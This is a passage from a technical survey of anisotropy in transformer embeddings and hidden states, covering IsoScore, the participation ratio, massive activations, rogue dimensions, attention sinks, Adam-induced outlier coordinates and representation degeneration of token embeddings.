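5. Rescale k, which lies between 1 and d, to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1).

The formula for k looks complicated, but k is just the participation ratio. Because λ̂ has squared length d, the squared distance in step 3 is

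d − 2Σλ̂ + d = 2(d − Σλ̂).

The rescaling in step 2 makes Σλ̂ equal to √d · Σλ / √(Σλ²), which is √(d·PR). Dividing the squared distance by 2(d − √d) gives δ², so

δ²(d − √d) = d − √(d·PR).

Substituting this into step 4 leaves k = (√(d·PR))² / d = PR, and therefore

IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(d − 1).

Published figures are consistent with this. For points sampled from a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1, Rudman and colleagues report k = 1.6105, and the participation ratio of the underlying distribution is 1.6. Parupudi lists IsoScore next to what appears to be the participation ratio divided by d, and the two columns differ by at most 0.002 across nineteen encoders. The algebra also contradicts the IsoScore paper's conclusion that the hidden states of GPT and GPT-2 fail to use even one dimension evenly, because the number of dimensions in that calculation can't be less than 1.

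Rudman and colleagues ran six tests on synthetic data to compare IsoScore with other measures. These included the variance explained by a chosen number of components and intrinsic dimension, which is used to study local structure and which they estimated from distances between neighbouring points.

| What the measure should do | IsoScore | Average cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained |
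|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the mean | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Ignore the scale of the covariance | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Fall as one variance grows | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ignore rotation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Rise in proportion to the dimensions used | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Reflect the proportions of a ball and a line mixed together | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

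IsoScore's perfect record is limited evidence in its favor, because the tests are based on the assumption that isotropy is a property of the covariance matrix alone, which is the point in dispute. The comparison also left out the participation ratio, which would have passed every test too if divided by the dimension d.

Some of the individual failures are also questionable. Average cosine fails the scale test because the test cloud had a mean of (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). With a zero mean, it would have stayed at zero at every scale. The partition score fails the rotation test because it rose from 0.45 to 0.67 when a centred two-dimensional Gaussian cloud was rotated. The score should not have changed, because the eigenvectors rotate with the data. The cloud has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its principal components, which gives a score of exp(−0.8), or 0.45. Test directions 30 degrees away from the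 components would give exp(−0.4), or 0.67. A program that read the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of its columns would use exactly those directions after the rotation, so a coding error is the likely cause.

In the last test, the score should be 0.5 when half the points come from a ball and half from a line. By the formula above, IsoScore gives 0.5 only if the line has the same total variance as the ball. If the line were three times as long, the score would fall to 0.07. Variance weights each point by its squared distance from the mean, so distant points strongly affect every measure in this family.

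### Four clouds compared

Four synthetic clouds in 768 dimensions show which measures respond to which kind of anisotropy. The first is a centred Gaussian ball with variance 1 in every coordinate. The second is the same ball moved 27.7 from the origin. The third is centred, with variance 768 in one coordinate and 1 in the others. The fourth is the first section's example of axis clustering, with 1,536 equal clusters, each practically a point, 27.7 from the origin. The values below are for the ideal distributions, without sampling error.

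| Measure | Centred ball | Displaced ball | One long coordinate | Tight clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Partition score, all directions | 1 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Partition score, eigenvectors of WᵀW | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 1 |
| Top-component share | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.50 | 0.0013 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 753 | 753 | 738 | 753 |
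| Participation ratio | 768 | 768 | 4.0 | 768 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 768 | 768 | 55 | 768 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 768 | 768 | 708 | 768 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 |

Average cosine and the mean-norm ratio distinguish only the displaced ball from the centred one, while the covariance measures distinguish only the cloud with the long coordinate. Researchers therefore need one measure of each kind to detect both a common shift and concentrated variance.

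The covariance measures also disagree with one another on the third cloud. Its total variance is 1,535, and half of that lies along the long coordinate. The participation ratio is 1,535²/(768² + 767), or about 4, because the square of 768 dominates the denominator. The other half of the variance is spread evenly over 767 directions, so it takes 738 components to reach 98% of the total, nearly as many as for a perfect ball. The effective number of directions is 4, 55, 708 or 738, depending on the definition, so saying that a model "uses" some number of dimensions means little without stating the definition.

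The clusters have the same mean and covariance matrix as the centred ball, so neither group of measures can distinguish them. The partition score can if it covers all directions, because Z depends on the whole distribution, not only its mean and covariance. The eigenvector estimate of the score can fail, because when every eigenvalue is equal, any set of perpendicular directions will serve as eigenvectors. If the software returns the coordinate axes, Z is the same along all of them. The full score is not practical either. In a sample of 10,000 points from a perfect ball, a test direction that runs through one of the points makes that point's term about e^27.7, or 10¹², which dominates the sum and brings the score below 10⁻⁷. Kurtosis works better here, since it is 768 for each coordinate of the clusters and 3 for the ball. For clusters away from the coordinate axes, researchers need a probe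 that searches over directions, such as Bird's rotating cone.

### Sample size

Small samples make a round cloud look uneven, because some directions show more variance than others by chance. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* reports that 256 samples from a 64-dimensional isotropic Gaussian have a participation ratio of about 51. For n samples from a Gaussian cloud, the approximate rule is

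1/PR(sample) = 1/PR(true) + 1/n,

which gives 51.2 in this case. A perfect ball in 768 dimensions would have a measured ratio of about 434 with 1,000 samples, 713 with 10,000 and 762 with 100,000. Meyer and Buys computed IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per layer. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a perfectly round cloud would then score only about 0.55.

Sampling error matters much less for clouds whose variance is concentrated. With 1,000 samples, a true ratio of 4 comes out as 3.98. Sampling error also has fairly little effect on the top component's share of the variance. When there are as many samples as dimensions, it makes the largest eigenvalue of an isotropic cloud about four times too big, but in 4,096 dimensions that is only 0.1% of the total variance. Sampling error can therefore make a nearly isotropic cloud look moderately uneven, but it can't produce the extreme concentration that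 researchers report in language models.

### Outliers and the choice of tokens

A few unusual tokens can produce anisotropy. In many transformers, a small number of hidden states, often at the start of the text, have enormous values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the top component's share of the variance in middle layers, first on all tokens and then without those most likely to be outliers. "Special tokens" here are markers that the software adds, such as one for the beginning of a text.

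| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, the first positions made up at most 1.3% of the tokens. To raise the share to 97%, these few points must lie nearly 50 times as far from the other points as the others typically lie from their own centre. Massive activations can also occur later in the text, so the high figures for Pythia and Qwen after the exclusions don't show that ordinary tokens are concentrated in those models.

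In the newer Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed outliers by length instead of position, dropping the roughly 0.8% of hidden states that were more than five times as long as the median. The top component's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. Holmström and colleagues' figure of two components for this model comes from layer 14, so it probably describes a tiny minority of tokens, while the rest spread over many directions. This would also explain why, in layers with such low component counts, a classifier could still identify a token's language with 96–99% accuracy from the directions outside the top components.

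Removing 0.8% of the vectors can change Qwen's average cosine of 0.99 by at most about 0.03, because every vector has length 1 in that calculation. The common shift must therefore be present in ordinary tokens, even if the variance concentration is not.

Outliers can also make centring counterproductive by creating a narrow cone where there was none. In the earlier example, 99% of the vectors have length 1 and spread evenly, while 1% have length 100 and share a direction. The mean vector has length 1 and comes entirely from the outliers. Subtracting it shifts all the ordinary vectors in the opposite direction, and the average cosine between them rises from 0 to about 0.5.

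Even routine settings can change the result. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without the marker that normally opens a text, the top component's share after excluding the first position was 91%, compared with 3% with it. For Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the marker reduced the share on all tokens from 76.5% to 8.8%. Passage length also matters. In a layer of Pythia-160M, the share fell from 88% with passages of 128 tokens to 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Longer passages contain proportionally fewer first positions, which probably accounts for much of the decline.

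The choice of layer can matter just as much. In Pythia-1.4B, the top component accounted for 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at layer 23, near the output. A single measurement from a middle layer is therefore a poor guide to the vectors the model uses to make its predictions.

Image models have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, Delisle and Tan found that the top component accounted for 96% of the variance between image patches. The share was 4% in a version trained with registers, extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results without overwriting background patches.

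## Is the cone produced by a few coordinates?

A few unusual coordinates can account for most of the average cosine, much as a few unusual tokens can account for most of the variance. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in all four transformers they examined and called them rogue dimensions. They concluded that the narrow cone is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to outliers. Later studies also found large coordinates in much newer models, and showed that some of these models stop working without them.

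### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|).

Averaging the i-th term over many random pairs gives coordinate i's contribution to the average cosine. With enough pairs, this is nearly ūᵢ², where ū is the mean unit vector from the last section. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the total. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the contributions on 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows their results for the most anisotropic layer of each transformer, followed by two sets of fixed word vectors.

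| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Largest contribution | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| word2vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

In layer 10 of XLNet, another transformer, a single coordinate contributed 99.0%. In its last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

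The direction of ū always accounts for the whole average cosine, even when the vectors form a ball displaced from the origin. In these models, surprisingly, that direction nearly coincides with a coordinate axis. A rotation would spread the same shift over all 768 coordinates without changing any cosine. Calling the cone an artefact is therefore too strong, because the mean does lie far from the origin. But we can learn almost nothing about the other 767 coordinates from a high average cosine in XLNet.

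### Which pairs look similar

Adding the same vector to every token's representation mostly preserves how pairs rank by similarity. To test whether rogue dimensions change that ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most and correlated the new cosines with the original ones. With one coordinate removed, the squared correlation (r²) was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in layer 12 of XLNet, so the remaining 767 coordinates explained less than 5% of the variation in the original similarities. For word2vec, r² was 0.998.

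In GPT-2's layer 11, by contrast, removing one coordinate left r² at 0.967, but removing three reduced it to 0.352. These three contributed almost equally to the average cosine, and they probably rise and fall together, so the remaining two can substitute for the one removed.

Rogue dimensions must therefore vary between tokens, so they concentrate variance as well as adding a common shift. The XLNet figures also suggest this, since the average cosine in the last layer would be about 0.99 if the large coordinate were always 180, but it was at most 0.887.

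Much of this variation depended on punctuation and position. Full stops and the first token of the input often had distinctive values. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between other tokens. Since each input had 128 tokens, only about one random pair in 64 included a first token. Such pairs hardly affect the average cosine, but they can strongly affect r² if their cosines are extreme.

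As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This gives every coordinate the same variance but, unlike whitening, leaves the correlations between them. They tested it on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, averaging each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. The last layers, which earlier studies had found poor at representing word meaning, then did about as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance.

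### Do the networks need the large coordinates?

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how much individual coordinates affect the model's predictions, which is the "bite" in their paper's title. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the change. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and they averaged it over 10,000 predictions per model. In the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing a coordinate that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more influence than ordinary coordinates, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

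Zeroing coordinates one at a time can underestimate their importance if they carry overlapping information, as GPT-2's three seem to. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) removed all the outlier coordinates of the last layer together, which greatly changed the predictions. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When only the outliers remained, the models predicted a few words, mostly very common ones such as "the", "and" and "in". The paper infers that these coordinates favour frequent words, which are sensible default guesses.

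The effects can be much larger in earlier layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations, which distort measurements of variance, as values that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median in their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

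When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these four numbers to zero in layer 2, where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each number to its average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on the numbers being large, but they carry little information about the particular text, so they are in effect constants, like the bias terms in many networks.

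This dependence is not universal. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
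| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |

They found no clear way to predict which models would fail. GPT-2 is one of the two clearest cases of "no bite", but it is also one of the models that hardly depend on their massive activations, so it is a poor guide to models such as Llama and Mistral.

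### Attention to uninformative tokens

Massive activations are closely connected with attention. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, and the weights must add up to 1 even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads put most of the weight on an uninformative token such as the first one, a pattern called an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2-7B concentrated on the tokens with massive activations as soon as those activations appeared. The contribution of those tokens to the output was nearly the same at every position.

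*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. This pushes it towards a particular direction, which an early feed-forward network greatly amplifies. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Each later layer normalises the vector before using it, and the few huge values then outweigh all the rest. The attention heads therefore receive almost identical inputs for different first tokens, which gives them a fixed target for surplus attention.

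The amplification comes from the design of the feed-forward network, which multiplies two functions of its input. When one input coordinate is large, the output can grow with its square. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate triggers the amplification in each of six models. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, where a value of about 8.8 leads to outputs of around 400. When they fed the network random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in either of two other coordinates. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had explained the amplification by assuming that the activation function passes its input through almost unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of the six models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026)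 likewise finds that massive activations emerge within one layer, and adds that their direction then stays stable.

Massive activations affect too few tokens to explain a high average cosine, because a cone requires coordinates that are large, with the same sign, in most tokens. Researchers working on model compression had already described "outlier features", coordinates that are large in many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

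Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report "residual sinks", coordinates that are large across most tokens, in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have residual sinks but no massive activations. In Qwen3-235B the two kinds of outlier overlap at coordinate 1423, which exceeds 1,000 in the first token and is unusually large in most others. In current models, residual sinks are the most likely counterparts to XLNet's rogue dimension.

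### How a coordinate can matter without being read

Qiu and colleagues argue that residual sinks control the scale of the other coordinates. Most current transformers use RMSNorm, which divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then multiplies the result by a learned weight. One very large coordinate raises the root mean square, which shrinks the other coordinates.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its root mean square is 1.86, so RMSNorm reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.54 and the large one to 54. If the large one were 200, the ordinary ones would shrink to 0.30. Qiu and colleagues found that RMSNorm's learned weights for outlier coordinates are far below average, for example 0.006 against a mean of about 1. Multiplying by that weight reduces the 54 to 0.32, which is smaller than the ordinary coordinates.

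In this example, two otherwise unrelated tokens that share the large coordinate have a cosine of 0.71 before normalisation and almost exactly 0 after it. The hidden states form a cone, but the vectors that the next step receives do not. The large coordinate still influences those vectors by changing the size of their other coordinates.

This account also changes the interpretation of the experiment on GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates by setting their parameters in the normalisation step to zero, so the large value still entered the division that rescales the other coordinates. In the last layer, they therefore measured only the coordinate's direct contribution, which Qiu and colleagues would expect to be small. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the values before normalisation, which removed both the direct contribution and the effect on rescaling.

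Qiu and colleagues tested their explanation by training models with 2 billion parameters. Capping hidden-state values at 100 or less made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. They then added learned gates that multiply the vectors directly, as another way to rescale them. In a model that already had gates in its attention layers, adding gates after normalisation lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The networks seem to need some way to rescale their vectors, but it does not have to be an outlier.

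### Why outliers sit on single coordinates

A model's need for one large component does not explain why that component lies along a coordinate axis. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a feature that points in a random direction typically contributes about 1/√1280, or 2.8%, of its size to each coordinate. Yet a typical layer in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied at Anthropic had 20 to 60 coordinates with outlying values, so something in the network or its training must make the coordinate axes a privileged basis.

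Elhage and colleagues first suspected that layer normalisation caused the outliers, because it has a separate learned scale for each coordinate and subtracts the average over coordinates. They trained a model whose normalisation had a single scale and no subtraction. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were at least as pronounced.

Elhage and colleagues also found evidence against another possible cause, limited numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. When they rotated all the hidden states of the trained model, the loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the hidden states and the layers that read and write them. Both models learned as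 well as the original, and their hidden states had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, which indicates no outliers.

In the first of these models, every layer used the same rotation, and outliers reappeared when Elhage and colleagues looked at the vectors in the rotated coordinates that the layers use for their calculations. In the second, each layer had its own rotation, and only slight traces of outliers remained. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the network stores its weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

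The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimiser for training transformers. Adam divides the change to each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the same amount. A gradient along one axis moves one weight, while a gradient of the same length spread over 100 weights moves all of them, making the step ten times as long. Ordinary gradient descent would take equally long steps in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) examines this difference mathematically in models that are products of two matrices.

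Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the explanation directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They could not explain how Adam's scaling produces outliers.

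It is also unclear whether Adam benefits from the coordinate axes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained transformers less well when they randomly rotated the parameter space. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss, but they rotated only the hidden states.

### Training without outliers

Outliers make models hard to compress. Storing numbers in 4 bits allows only 16 different values, and if these must span a range that includes one huge activation, most of the others round to nearly the same number. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to train models without outliers.

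In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined three changes. They trained everything except the embeddings with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, instead of Adam. They gave each normalisation step a single scale, and they added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread any outliers over many coordinates. Together, these changes reduced excess kurtosis from 1,819 to 0.04 in models with 1.4 billion parameters, while average accuracy on ten benchmarks went from 41.5 to 41.4. Outliers were also absent in a longer run on a trillion tokens. After compression to 4 bits, that model scored 35.7, compared with 26.5 for one trained with Adam.

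No single change was enough to prevent outliers. With Muon alone, excess kurtosis was 1,575, and adding one of the other two changes left it at 67 or 703. When Muon also trained the embeddings, so that Adam was not used at all, excess kurtosis was 361. Adam is therefore not the only cause of outliers in a model of this size. The experiment at Anthropic showed that outliers can form under Adam without separate normalisation scales, but those scales could still be a second cause.

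Other changes target the link between massive activations and attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned target for surplus attention. Massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same, but Owen and colleagues found that this change does not work in every model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a penalty used in audio-visual speech recognition that makes later sink tokens less similar to the first token and also reduces massive activations.

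Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters. Normalising each layer's output as well as its input reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. A gate that depends on the current hidden state reduced the largest activation to about 200 and nearly eliminated attention sinks, again without harming perplexity. The sinks remained after the extra normalisation, as they did in Park, Lee and colleagues' model, so they do not depend on massive activations.

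The two groups that varied normalisation got different results when they removed it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, and perplexity stayed at about 10. When Qiu and colleagues did much the same, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues' baseline used a rate about 14 times as high as the other group's, and their model without normalisation trained successfully only after they cut the rate to about a ninth.

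Removing the outliers does not necessarily remove the cone. Kurtosis detects a shift along a few coordinates, but if the mean vector points in a random direction, its coordinates look Gaussian however long it is. The word2vec vectors in the first table have a mild shift of this kind, with an average cosine of 0.13 and no coordinate contributing more than 3.1% of it. An excess kurtosis of 0.04 therefore shows that a model has no rogue dimensions, but the average cosine is still needed to tell whether its hidden states share a direction.

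## Why do token embeddings drift in a common direction?

Token embeddings have a weaker common shift than hidden states, but in many models it is still far too large to be chance. Explanations of the shift start at the model's output, where the vectors for different tokens compete. To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden state h with a vector eᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. These vectors are the output embeddings, and the products are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

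pᵢ = exp(eᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h).

Training lowers the loss −log pₜ, where t is the token that came next. Many models use weight tying, in which a single table supplies both the input and output embeddings, so any change to the table affects both. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied tables resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more than their input tables. They attribute this to gradients from the output, which dominate early in training.

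### Representation degeneration

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer with tied input and output embeddings to translate English into German. Almost every pair of its token embeddings had positive cosine similarity, and the embeddings formed a narrow cone in a two-dimensional plot. Word2vec vectors and an image classifier's class vectors surrounded the origin in the same kind of plot. Gao and colleagues called the cone "representation degeneration" and attributed it to rare tokens.

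Their argument begins with a token that never occurs in the training text. It is never the right answer, so it affects the loss only by taking probability from other tokens. At a hidden state h, the part of the loss that depends on its embedding w is

log(exp(h·w) + C),

where C is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. This falls whenever h·w falls. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving w along v lowers the loss everywhere, and the best position for w is infinitely far away. Gao and colleagues call v a uniformly negative direction.

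Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states is zero. If one were zero, the dot products with v would average zero under the same weights, so they could not all be negative. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation practically guarantees the condition. It rescales each hidden state to a vector z whose coordinates add up to zero, then applies a learned scale g and bias b to each coordinate, so that hⱼ = gⱼzⱼ + bⱼ. Dividing by gⱼ and adding up gives

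Σ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σ bⱼ/gⱼ,

which is the same number for every hidden state. Unless that number is exactly zero, all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

Rare tokens behave similarly. Gao and colleagues split the training text into sentences with and without a given rare token. The sentences without it dominate the loss, so under suitable smoothness conditions its best embedding is close to what it would be if the token never occurred. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their embeddings should end up close together. Most of the vocabulary is rare in this sense, since even a word as common as "is" makes up only about 1% of the English text.

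The argument has three weaknesses. The normalisation step shows that the hidden states are offset from the origin, but not by how much, and a tiny offset would push the embeddings only weakly in its direction. The proof also does not cover RMSNorm, now the more common choice, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean over coordinates and usually has no bias. Most importantly, Gao and colleagues treat all other parameters as fixed and already well trained, whereas hidden states and embeddings change together during training.

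Their remedy, cosine regularisation, adds the average cosine between embeddings to the loss. Because the average cosine is essentially the squared length of the mean unit vector, the added term penalises embeddings only for shifting in a common direction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that this penalty is not enough to rule out degeneration.

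### The common enemies effect

An explanation from 2021, called the common enemies effect, does not assume fixed parameters. At each prediction, training moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state and all other embeddings away from it. The direction changes with every hidden state, but any two tokens receive almost the same sequence of updates because each is rarely the correct token. The embeddings should therefore drift together as a displaced cloud rather than spread out into a true cone.

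Gao and colleagues did not centre the embeddings before plotting them, so their plot could not distinguish these two pictures. Measuring the partition-function score I(W) before and after centring can distinguish them. For a displaced ball with mean μ, the usual estimate of this score is exp(−|μ|).

| Model | Length of mean, \|μ\| | exp(−\|μ\|) | I(W) | I(W) after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
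| BERT-base, uncased | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| BERT-base, cased | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.53 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The formula comes close to the measured score for every model except GPT-2 medium, where one of the published figures may be wrong. The shift alone therefore accounts for most of the low scores.

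I(W) can be high for centred vectors just because they are short, but GPT-2 small's embeddings are not short, with an average length of about 4. If the centred embeddings are roughly Gaussian, its score of 0.91 means that no direction accounts for more than about 2% of the variance. The same calculation gives about 7% for RoBERTa-large, compared with 0.1% if the variance were equal in every direction, so RoBERTa-large's embeddings have some variance concentration as well as a shift.

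BERT's vocabulary allows a more direct test, because it includes 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in training. The output layer only pushed their embeddings away from hidden states, so these embeddings show the direction in which such pushes move a token. Their average cosine similarity was 0.63 with some of the rarest real tokens and 0.27 with some of the most frequent. Rare tokens have evidently moved in much the same direction as tokens that never occur.

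Token frequency also correlates modestly with the strongest singular directions of BERT's embedding table. The blog post *How word frequency affects language models* reports correlations of up to about 0.25, which means frequency accounts for at most about 6% of the variation along any one of these directions. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) provides stronger evidence from an intervention. Freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced degeneration across the whole vocabulary, which suggests that rare tokens cause the others to drift.

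### Why the pushes should cancel

The common enemies effect counts how many embeddings move away from a hidden state but ignores how far each one moves. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this matters. Raising token i's logit by a small amount changes the loss at a rate of pᵢ − δᵢₜ, where δᵢₜ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The logit is eᵢ·h, so the gradient for the embedding is

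gᵢ = −(δᵢₜ − pᵢ)h.

Each update pushes the embeddings of wrong tokens away from h in proportion to their probabilities, and pulls the correct token's embedding toward h in proportion to one minus its probability. Both the δᵢₜ and the pᵢ add up to 1 over the vocabulary, so the gradients add up to −(1 − 1)h = 0. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it leaves the mean embedding unchanged, however strongly individual tokens are pushed away. The same is true with momentum, which only adds up past gradients.

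Adam breaks the cancellation because it divides by the square root of v, a running average of past squared gradients, which differs from token to token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token, A, is correct. The table shows how far each embedding moves on the first step, in units of the learning rate, along a coordinate where h is 1.

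| Token | Probability | Gradient descent | Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.40 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.84 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.56 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On Adam's first step, all three token embeddings move the same distance. One moves towards the hidden state and two move away from it, so their mean moves away by a third of a step. With 50,000 tokens, one would move towards the hidden state and 49,999 would move away, so the mean would move away by almost a full step.

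On later steps, v depends on each token's past gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that during training it was roughly proportional to token frequency (R² = 0.85). Adam divides by the square root of v, so if one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam scales up its gradients about 100 times more, which explains why rare tokens drift furthest.

But unequal scaling alone does not produce a lasting drift. Once a token's predicted probability matches its frequency, the pushes and pulls on its embedding average to zero, and multiplying them all by a fixed factor doesn't change that. Early in training, the model gives rare tokens too much probability, so their net push is away from the hidden states, and Adam magnifies it. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) identifies a cause that persists after this early phase. A rare token's v, Adam's running average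 of its squared gradients, is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the large pull towards the hidden state. In the long gap that follows, v decays, so Adam scales up the small pushes away more and more.

Kar also derived an exact formula for the drift. Let mᵢ be token i's momentum along one coordinate and dᵢ the factor by which Adam multiplies it. The momenta add up to zero over the vocabulary, so the average of dᵢmᵢ equals their covariance, and at each step the mean embedding changes by

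−η Cov(dᵢ, mᵢ),

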